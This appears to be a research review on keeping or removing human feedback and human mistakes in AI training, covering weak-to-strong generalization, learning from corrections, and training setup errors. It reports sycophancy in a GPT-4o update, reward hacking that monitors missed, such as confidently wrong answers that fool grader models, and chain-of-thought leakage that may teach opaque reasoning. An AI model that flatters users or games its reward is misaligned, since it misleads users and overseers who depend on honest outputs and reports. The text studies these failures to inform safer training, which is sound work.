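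In the main experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, the results depended on the task. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly at GPT-2's level. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the weakest teachers produced almost no gain. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%. That last task is the closest to the human feedback in RLHF, so averaging out was weak on the task most relevant to this report's question.

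A student can surpass its teacher because it has knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. If the two tend to make mistakes on different questions, the teacher's labels can show the student what the task is without supplying every answer. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved a version of this for a simple model, in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on its own pretraining for the hard ones.

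Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student must gain under certain conditions. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher).

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them, so the student's guaranteed improvement over the teacher grows as its outputs differ more from the teacher's labels.

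Suppose four essays contain one, two, three and four correct points and deserve one mark per point. A teacher marks them generously and a little erratically. The student learns from the teacher's marks but can only use a straight-line rule, which adds a fixed amount for each correct point to a fixed starting mark. The rule that best fits the teacher's marks gives one mark per correct point, plus one extra mark for every essay.

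| Essay | Deserved mark | Teacher's mark | Student's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The teacher is two marks too high on the first and last essays, so its average squared error is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2. The student differs from the teacher by one mark on every essay, so their average squared disagreement is 1. The student's own error is also 1, exactly the limit that the inequality sets, 2 − 1. The student marks more consistently than the teacher, but it is still one mark too high on every essay, as the teacher is on average.

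The guarantee requires three assumptions. The set of rules that the student can learn must be convex, which means that a weighted average of any two rules in the set is also in the set. Straight lines form a convex set, as do the rules that a network can learn when fine-tuning adjusts only its last layer. The set must also contain the true rule. Finally, the student must find the rule in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels across all cases, not just a sample. Under these conditions, the teacher, the student and the true rule form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

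If the truth lies outside the set, the student can disagree with a teacher who is right. A student that had to give every essay the same mark would learn to give 2.5 from a perfect teacher. Its error would be 1.25, but the inequality would put it at no more than −1.25, which is impossible. Charikar and colleagues cover this case with an extra error term that grows with the distance between the truth and the best available rule. Other terms allow for a limited sample, and halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and partly relaxed the convexity assumption.

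### When the student can learn the teacher's mistakes

The inequality still holds when the student can learn its teacher's systematic error, but it then guarantees no improvement. If the teacher's only error had been to add one mark to every essay, the straight-line student would have matched the teacher perfectly, so both their disagreement and the guaranteed gain would have been zero.

A more capable student, one that can also use curved rules, can do worse. A parabola passes exactly through 3, 2, 3 and 6, so this student would copy all of the teacher's marks, and its error would rise from 1 to 2. The first student avoided the erratic marking only because it couldn't represent it. If the teacher's marks for the same essay had instead varied at random, even the flexible student could have averaged out the variation, given enough marks.

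Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in a test on science questions. When the student could easily reproduce the teacher's errors, it gained little. When they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the teacher's own, the student filtered out the random ones and ended up close to the original teacher's accuracy. A later theoretical analysis, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. The student can filter out the teacher's noise, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits the student too, even if the student could have learned it otherwise.

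In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky. But the teachers were small language models, whose mistakes may be hard for another model to imitate. Human mistakes may be easier to imitate, because pretraining text is full of them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that future models will probably have detailed internal representations of human behavior. Such a model could learn to predict what a rater would say instead of what is true.

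### What decides the outcome

The overall error rate is a poor guide to which outcome to expect. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss on an item is a weighted average of the loss against the correct label and the loss against wrong ones, with the weights set by that item's error rate. Suppose a company collects many yes-or-no labels for each question, and a tenth of all the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a model that learns the majority answer will get every question right. But if 60% of the labels are wrong on one question in six and the rest are all correct, the overall error rate is still 10%, and the same model will get 17% of the questions wrong, making it less accurate than the labels it was trained on.

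Concentrated errors do the most harm when they follow a simple rule, such as preferring the longer answer, and when the model did not learn the right answer in pretraining. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest items, student models learned this error much faster than they learned a weaker model's mistakes. The confidence term that worked so well on language tasks would presumably reinforce any error the student had already learned.

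Longer training also makes copying more likely. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they fitted the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point required correct labels, which a developer who depends on weak labels doesn't have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for stopping early and adds that the teacher's confidence should match its accuracy.

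Reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit a shared error when the flawed answers score higher, the model produces them often enough for training to reinforce them, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. The wrong explanation of the seasons is a good candidate, because raters who believe it will prefer it and it already appears in the model's pretraining data.

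## Mistakes and corrections as training material

A mistake paired with its correction can show a model how to recover after something has gone wrong, which a flawless example can't do.

### Learning to recover

*Imitation learning* trains a system to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a car's steering program learns only from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings never show how to steer back from the edge of the road, so once the car drifts there, the program has no example to follow.

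In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to supply the missing examples. The expert drives first, and the program trains on the recording. The program then drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the program on everything and repeat.

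To see why corrections help, suppose a program trained without them makes the wrong move 1% of the time in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, one such slip takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later move is wrong too. On a task of T steps, a slip at the first step causes T mistakes, a slip at the second causes T − 1, and so on. An average slip causes about T/2 mistakes and there are T chances to make one, so as long as slips are rare, the expected total grows with the square of T. Ross and colleagues put the upper limit at T²ε, where ε is the error rate.

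With corrections, ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself gets into. Let u be the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Suppose the expert drives the whole route once, and on each later run the program drives one more step before the expert takes over, until the program drives all T steps. Each extra step adds at most uε to the expected cost, so the program's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

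The table compares the two cases for an error rate of 1%, counting each wrong move as one mistake and assuming the expert could recover at once (u = 1).

| Steps | Expected mistakes if the program never recovers | Upper limit without corrections | Upper limit with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 100 | 1 |

Without corrections, making the task ten times longer multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 70, but with corrections the limit on mistakes rises only tenfold.

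The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the program encounters more varied situations than the expert does and may err in more than 1% of them. Corrections also help less when mistakes are hard to undo. If one wrong move sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of the task's length.

### When copying alone is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between copying and correction is smaller than researchers had thought. They analyse the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of its error rate at each step. They also assume that training uses the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's actual move. Developers already train language models with this loss.

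Foster and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the chance of a departure from the expert's moves depends on the number of recorded runs and not on their length. The expert must always make the same move in the same situation, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step and be able to match the expert exactly. If the chance of a departure is 10% and a departure ruins the whole run, the expected loss is at most one step out of 10, or 10 steps out of 100, so it grows in proportion to length even without corrections. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for every problem that meets the conditions, even if it consults the expert during training.

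Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game fit the theory because the learner's relative shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

People rarely meet the first condition, because they don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. When the expert's moves vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, but consulting the expert brings no general improvement in that case. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably help in practice, for example when the learner can't match the expert exactly. So the better argument for corrections is that demonstrations leave out situations an imperfect learner will reach, not that copying always fails on long tasks.

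### Text that keeps its mistakes

A language model's mistakes can compound, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it continues. Its training text contains few examples of recovering from mistakes, since authors usually delete theirs before publishing.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what happens when mistakes stay in the training data. They used computer-generated, school-level maths puzzles in which some quantities depend on others. A typical puzzle gives interrelated facts about a school's classrooms and asks how many backpacks the school has. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on.

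At the start of each solution step, the program inserted this kind of mistake with a fixed probability, followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. The researchers trained each model from scratch on the same amount of text, so a model that saw more mistakes saw fewer puzzles. The training puzzles needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test puzzles needed 23.

They also tried a cruder way of planting errors, inserting a quantity from a later step of the correct solution and then retracting it. This is easy to automate, but some of the retracted steps would have been valid at that point. The table shows accuracy on the hardest puzzles when the question came before the facts.

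| Chance of a planted error at each step | Accuracy with real errors | Accuracy with crude errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 54.7% |

Accuracy rose steadily as real errors became more common in the training data. Crude errors helped when they were rare but seriously reduced accuracy at a rate of 50%, perhaps because the model had seen so many correct steps retracted. Wrong corrections can teach a model to abandon good work.

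The models were trained on many mistakes but didn't learn to make them, because each particular mistake was less common than each correct step. Suppose two quantities are ready to calculate, eight are not, and half of all attempts start with an error. Each correct start then appears 25% of the time and each wrong one only about 6%, so the most likely start is still correct. If the program inserted the same error every time, however, that error would appear in 50% of attempts and become the most likely start. When the chance of a planted error was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per puzzle on average. There was generally no need to exclude the wrong steps from the training objective.

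The experiment also separated detecting an error from correcting it. Models trained only on flawless solutions often had internal signs that a step was wrong just after starting it. A detector built from these signs was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. When the researchers used the detector to make the model rewrite suspect steps, accuracy on the hardest puzzles rose only from 78% to 80%. Part 2.1 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), helps to explain the small gain. Many of the models' mistakes came from a wrong internal judgement about which quantities were ready to be calculated, not from chance in choosing words, so another attempt could easily repeat them.

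The ability to correct mistakes was also hard to add after pretraining. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on examples of correction using LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters. The model improved little and sometimes got worse. Retraining all the parameters worked, but took as much data as the original training. They conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining. That advice may not apply to commercial models, whose pretraining text already contains some corrections in forum arguments, errata and records of software changes.

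### Dead ends in a search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied less clear-cut mistakes in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one can calculate 74 + 24 = 98 and 36 + 44 = 80, then subtract. A player who starts with 44 − 36 = 8 hasn't made an arithmetical error but may have to backtrack.

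"Stream of Search" compared a model trained on 500,000 perfect solutions with one trained on written records of searches for solutions to the same problems, including the dead ends. Twelve simple search strategies produced these records, and only 57% of the searches found a solution. Even so, the model trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on perfect solutions.

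The comparison somewhat favors the search model. It could try many combinations before it ran out of space, and it got credit if a correct path appeared anywhere in its output, while the other model had learned to write down a single path. Some of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts, though the search model had to learn from the records how to use them. It still did slightly worse than the average of the search strategies that produced its training data, although those programs could rely on exact arithmetic and the model had to do its own.

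Further training with rewards for correct answers added about five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the twelve strategies could solve. Although the models had first learned by copying mediocre searches, checking their final answers let them improve on those searches.

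### Whether the mistakes have to be human

None of these experiments needed a person to make the mistakes. In DAgger, the mistakes are the learner's own. Ye and colleagues generated theirs with a program, and Gandhi and colleagues used automatic search. The corrections don't have to come from a person either. In one of the tests by Ross and colleagues, on the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program.

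A model's own failures may be especially useful because they show where it goes wrong. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a method that inserts the steps of a known solution into a model's failed search at points where the search went astray. The resulting text shows the model getting from its own mistake to the right answer, and is easier to learn from because it resembles what the model already writes.

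Work in 2025 suggested that models can learn self-correction with even less guidance. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. As training continued, the model went back over its steps and revised them more often. Other researchers then found similar behaviour in the model DeepSeek had started from, so the training may have strengthened an existing behaviour.

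Also in 2025, Gandhi and other colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked more often, improved much more. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of checking and backtracking, even when those examples ended in wrong answers. A flawed example can therefore teach a useful method, as long as later training rewards correct results.

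Self-correction is still unreliable when no such check exists. For example, the agents that attempted unpublished research questions in 2026 mostly failed to act on the faults their automatic reviewers found. This resembles the gap between finding errors and correcting them in the maths puzzles, though research papers are far harder to repair.

The successful experiments all relied on some way to check for mistakes, such as a program that tracked which quantities were ready or a target number. Developers with such a check can generate as many mistakes as they need and don't have to preserve human ones for this purpose. No program can reliably insert a mistake into the reply to a grieving user and supply the right correction, so a person may have to do both.

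Real misconceptions with good corrections are also better training material than random errors for a model that tutors children. The model needs to recognise mistakes such as the belief that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer, and explain why they are wrong. A program that planted arbitrary errors in essays about the seasons would rarely produce that belief.

### What a mistake shows about what someone wants

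Some mistakes show what a person was trying to get, even without a correction. Suppose Mina passes a doughnut stall on her way home to dinner. She values the dinner at 4, and a doughnut would spoil it. The AI assistant that plans her meals hasn't determined whether she values doughnuts at 0 or 1.

If Mina plans perfectly, she walks past the stall whether or not she likes doughnuts, so the assistant can't learn from her behaviour whether she likes them. If she is short-sighted and considers only the next few minutes, she buys a doughnut if she likes them and walks past if she doesn't. An assistant that knows she is short-sighted can therefore learn whether she likes doughnuts from a single walk, even though eating one is a mistake by her own standards.

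Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour in many settings. They simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and calculated how much an observer who knew the bias could infer about their goals. In small random environments, all but one of the biases they tested could, at the right strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality.

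In a driving simulation, an observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had, which takes two bits of information. A far-sighted driver merged the same way whatever their preferences, so they revealed almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, so their behaviour revealed about one bit.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Suppose the assistant wrongly assumes that Mina weighs up the whole evening and makes only random slips. It also considers that she might value a doughnut at 4, as much as dinner. Under the choice formula from the first section, she would buy a doughnut about 5% of the time if she valued it at 1, and 50% of the time if she valued it at 4. After one purchase, the assistant therefore raises its odds that the value is 4 rather than 1 about tenfold, and it may start serving her doughnuts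 for dinner. Reward models that use this formula can make the same kind of error about raters.

Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random noise could be worse than learning nothing from a person's behaviour. Knowing roughly what kind of bias the person had was often enough to avoid the worst results, even if the observer misjudged its strength. But all of the people were simulated, and the researchers chose a single bias for each. Real people have several biases at once, and there is no complete list of human biases.

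The assistant can't learn Mina's bias just by watching her for longer, because behaviour alone doesn't determine it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those same actions.

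Mina's purchase fits at least four accounts:

- She prefers dinner but is short-sighted.
- She is perfectly rational, and whatever she does is exactly what she wants.
- She is perfectly irrational, and whatever she does is exactly what she wants least.
- She wants nothing and buys doughnuts out of habit.

With enough detail, each account can fit anything Mina does, so watching her in new situations can't rule any of them out. But they imply very different ways to help her. The assistant should steer her away from the stall if the first account is true, leave her alone if the second is, and obstruct everything she does if the third is.

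Choosing the simplest account, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The last three accounts are short, because each adds a single rule to a description of what Mina does. The first also has to specify how short-sighted she is, when and about what. Simplicity can't even distinguish a sensible account from its reverse, in which she has the opposite wants and acts against them, because reversing both her wants and how she pursues them takes only a short extra instruction.

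The proof that some absurd accounts are among the simplest assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex, and they support this with evidence about how varied and intricate human biases are. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on that conjecture.

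People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable decision. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. Chan and colleagues could measure the value of a known bias because they had specified it. A developer who wants to learn from real mistakes needs another source of knowledge about the bias.

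Corrections are one possible source of evidence. If Mina says after dinner that she wishes she had skipped the doughnut, most people would conclude that the purchase was a mistake. But her remark is also behaviour, and the perverse account can explain it by supposing that she says the opposite of what she means. The remark supports the first account only if the assistant assumes that what people say on reflection is a better guide to what they want than what they do at the time. That assumption is often sensible, but people also express regret out of politeness or guilt, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

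## Human mistakes in setting up automated training

A company that stops using raters still needs people to set up the training. They choose the objective, write or buy the tests, select the data and decide when to stop. The case for preservation assumes that these people make mistakes too, and that automated training passes the mistakes on to the model.

### Errors that move from the operator to the designer

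*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Much of the paper concerns operators who lose their skills through disuse, but it begins with the designer. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system, but the designer's own errors remain and can be a major source of trouble. The designer also leaves operators with whatever tasks he or she couldn't work out how to automate, and gives little thought to how they will manage them.

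Automating AI training can replace many random errors with a few systematic ones. A mistake in the code that calculates the reward can spoil every score, whereas a rater's mistake spoils only one label. USENIX's *ACME*, a set of slides applying Bainbridge's argument to computing, adds that design errors are harder to detect and fix than operators' errors.

Bainbridge had no figures for how often designers make mistakes. People who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others. Reporting of errors in AI is selective too. Developers chose to disclose the cases below, so the cases show that setup errors happen but not how often.

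Bainbridge also explained why these errors can last. People can't watch a quiet process attentively for more than about half an hour, so designers add an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a building starts losing heat, the thermostat runs the boiler more, and the temperature stays normal until the boiler can't keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Training can hide faults in a similar way, because it adjusts the model to raise whatever score the code produces, and a rising score looks like success even if the score is wrong.

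Unlike a pilot, who can't switch off an aircraft in mid-air, a company can usually stop a training run and lose only time and money, as long as somebody notices the problem.

### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a setup error at OpenAI that caused an obvious failure while the team was asleep. They were using RLHF to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy tone. Raters picked the best of four continuations, under instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

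While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. The two reversals seem to have cancelled out for the penalty, because the model kept writing natural English while it pursued the opposite of what the raters wanted. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

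The reward model learned from the raters' honest labels which text was worst, and the reversed sign made that text the target. The formula from the first section shows how strong the effect can be. In an invented example, the starting model writes something explicit once in 1,000 attempts, explicit text scores 2 points below other text, and β is 0.2. Correct training divides the odds of explicit text by e^10, or about 22,000, so it appears roughly once in 22 million attempts. With the sign reversed, training multiplies the odds by 22,000 instead, and about 96% of the output is explicit. More accurate labels would not have helped, because a reward model that recognised explicit text more reliably would also have steered training towards it more reliably.

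The researchers discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production when they see a fault. It would have let any rater halt the training. In some of these experiments, raters kept judging new outputs while the model trained, so they were in a good position to notice the problem. But the task only let them choose the least bad of four continuations.

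An automatic check could also have caught this bug. Before training, a program could have rated one cheerful text and one explicit text and confirmed that the cheerful one scored higher. A graph of the score during training would not have revealed the bug, because the reversed score would have shown steady improvement all night.

Ziegler and colleagues made a less obvious mistake when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. One model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy.

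Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. But the researchers had wanted raters to judge overall quality, and they admit that they failed to detect and penalise raters who mainly checked for copying. Collecting labels while the model trained had made the raters' work harder to monitor. A program can easily count copied sentences, but somebody first had to realise that copying was worth counting.

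### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a setup error can get past much more elaborate checks. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that staff combine several separately tested changes into each update. During reinforcement learning, they score answers with several reward signals and choose the weight of each.

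This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.2. Each change alone leaves the flattering answer 0.3 points behind, but all three together put it 0.1 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. The post-mortem includes no such measurements, so it's unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

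Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support that impression because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

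The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In this case, users' approval probably helped to cause the problem, which supports removal. But human testers also gave the only warning before launch, which supports preservation. Users pressed a button to show whether they liked an answer, while testers compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI had said it wanted. A company could give less weight to users' ratings and more to testers' assessments.

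A test for sycophancy might well have stopped the release, and OpenAI said it would add one. It also promised to block future launches based on testers' judgements, even when the metrics look good. The second promise matters more for faults that nobody has written a test for yet.

### Reasoning that the reward code should not have read

Many recent models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. If the training score also depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while behaving no better. Developers who want to rely on the chain of thought as evidence therefore try to keep it out of the scoring.

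In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

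This kind of mistake is harder to notice than a reversed sign because it doesn't necessarily make the output look worse. The model still completes its tasks, and its reasoning may look more reassuring. More raters wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in what the software passed to the scorer.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have caught the mistake. Redwood says an earlier, separate error, which exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, should have prompted Anthropic to change its procedures.

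Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. If it affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. To recognize the error, the inspector would also have to know that the reward code wasn't supposed to receive the reasoning.

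A program could do a similar test on a much larger scale by altering only the chain of thought in finished episodes and scoring them again. If the scores changed by more than their usual random variation, the reasoning must be reaching the scorer. Redwood's author estimates that it should have taken a few hours of work to notice the error in the earlier models and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process to prevent it, but calls this wild speculation about a company whose internal workings outsiders can't see. Redwood also accepts that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend much on reading the chain of thought, so protecting it wasn't a top priority.

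Before training, Anthropic also looks for tasks whose scoring a model could exploit or whose instructions don't match what the reward code rewards. Staff fixed the many faults this check found, but Anthropic knows the check missed others and hasn't measured how well it works. During training, automatic monitors look for *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In a test on known hacks, the monitors flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. One hack they didn't reliably detect was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader model accepted it, as human raters sometimes do.

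Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic revised it to make clear that it had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. In any case, monitors that look for cheating by the model aren't designed to find a mistake in how the model is connected to its scorer.

### Answer keys written by people

Verifiable rewards are still open to human error, because people write the questions and supply the right answers, and even experts get a surprising number of these wrong. Using a program to compare two numbers avoids the mistakes that human graders can make when they are tired or impressed by confident prose.

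FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test, of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians write and vet. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software marks the answer right or wrong. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, released a corrected version on 12 June 2026, about a year and a half after the original. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest problems had errors at a similar rate, in 19 out of 50.

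AI models helped find the errors. A month before the correction, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before publishing corrected scores. The final share of problems with errors was higher, perhaps because the reviewers found more errors or the total includes less serious ones.

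Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that models' scores rose across the board after the correction, while their rankings stayed broadly the same. This suggests that many of the faulty problems had been rejecting correct answers. If all of them had done so, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original version. The errors therefore mattered little for identifying the best model but a great deal for judging how close the models were to solving every problem.

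The 42% figure applies to one benchmark, and the tasks companies use for training may be more or less reliable. Training tasks are often much easier to write, but companies need far more of them and may check each one less carefully. Anthropic found many faults in its own training tasks, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to public tests.

The harm to training depends on whether a faulty test rejects good work or accepts bad work. If an answer key rejects the correct solution, the model gets no credit for finding it, and the problem is mostly wasted unless the model happens to produce the wrong answer in the key. If a test accepts bad work, like the key from the first section that accepts any answer containing the word "tilt", training reinforces that work every time it passes. This second fault is also easier to overlook, because a wrong answer that passes looks like a success,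 while a strong model's unexpected failure gives reviewers a reason to recheck the key.

The FrontierMath correction somewhat supports the case for removal, because automated reviewers found errors that human experts had missed. But when a model's answer differs from the answer key, either could be wrong. Epoch had people decide which was right. If it had replaced each disputed answer with the model's, some of the model's mistakes could have entered the key.

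## What can replace human feedback

Developers have four main substitutes for a human rater: the result of a game, a model that applies written principles, a program that checks answers, and labels that a model works out for itself. The case for removing human feedback depends on these substitutes making fewer or less harmful errors than people, while the case for keeping it depends on people supplying something the substitutes lack. Both can be true of the same substitute, because each still relies on some human input.

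### Self-play

In 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier versions had started from records of human games, but this one was given the rules and began by playing random moves.

In each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used those estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then guided a stronger search in the next round.

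After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one played much better.

Self-play in Go is the clearest success for removing human feedback, and it depended on a score that is almost never wrong. That score comes from the rules of the game, which people wrote and which define who has won. No similar score can settle a debate about the seasons between two copies of a model that share the same misconception. Even in Go, self-play left weaknesses that researchers found years later.

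### AI feedback guided by written principles

Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* in December 2022 to replace human judgements about harmful answers. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers and a judge model picks whichever better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, and the rest of the process works like RLHF.

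People wrote the principles, and in the original work they also supplied all the comparisons about helpfulness. A page of principles is much easier to inspect than 100,000 ratings, and a company can change it in an afternoon. The method also works on questions without an answer key. Given a principle such as "choose the kinder reply", a judge model can compare two replies to a grieving user. But its choice depends on what it learned to treat as kind, and if that is slightly wrong, the error affects every comparison.

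AI judges now select pretraining text too. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings of educational value. Training on it improved results on a broad knowledge test by 12% compared with unfiltered pages. People had still chosen educational value as the criterion. *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (Lao, 2026) argues that human choices also shape unlabelled image collections. An image search for "cup" mostly returns centred cups with the handle on the right, because that is how people photograph cups, and a model trained on such pictures learns from those choices.

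### Verifiable rewards

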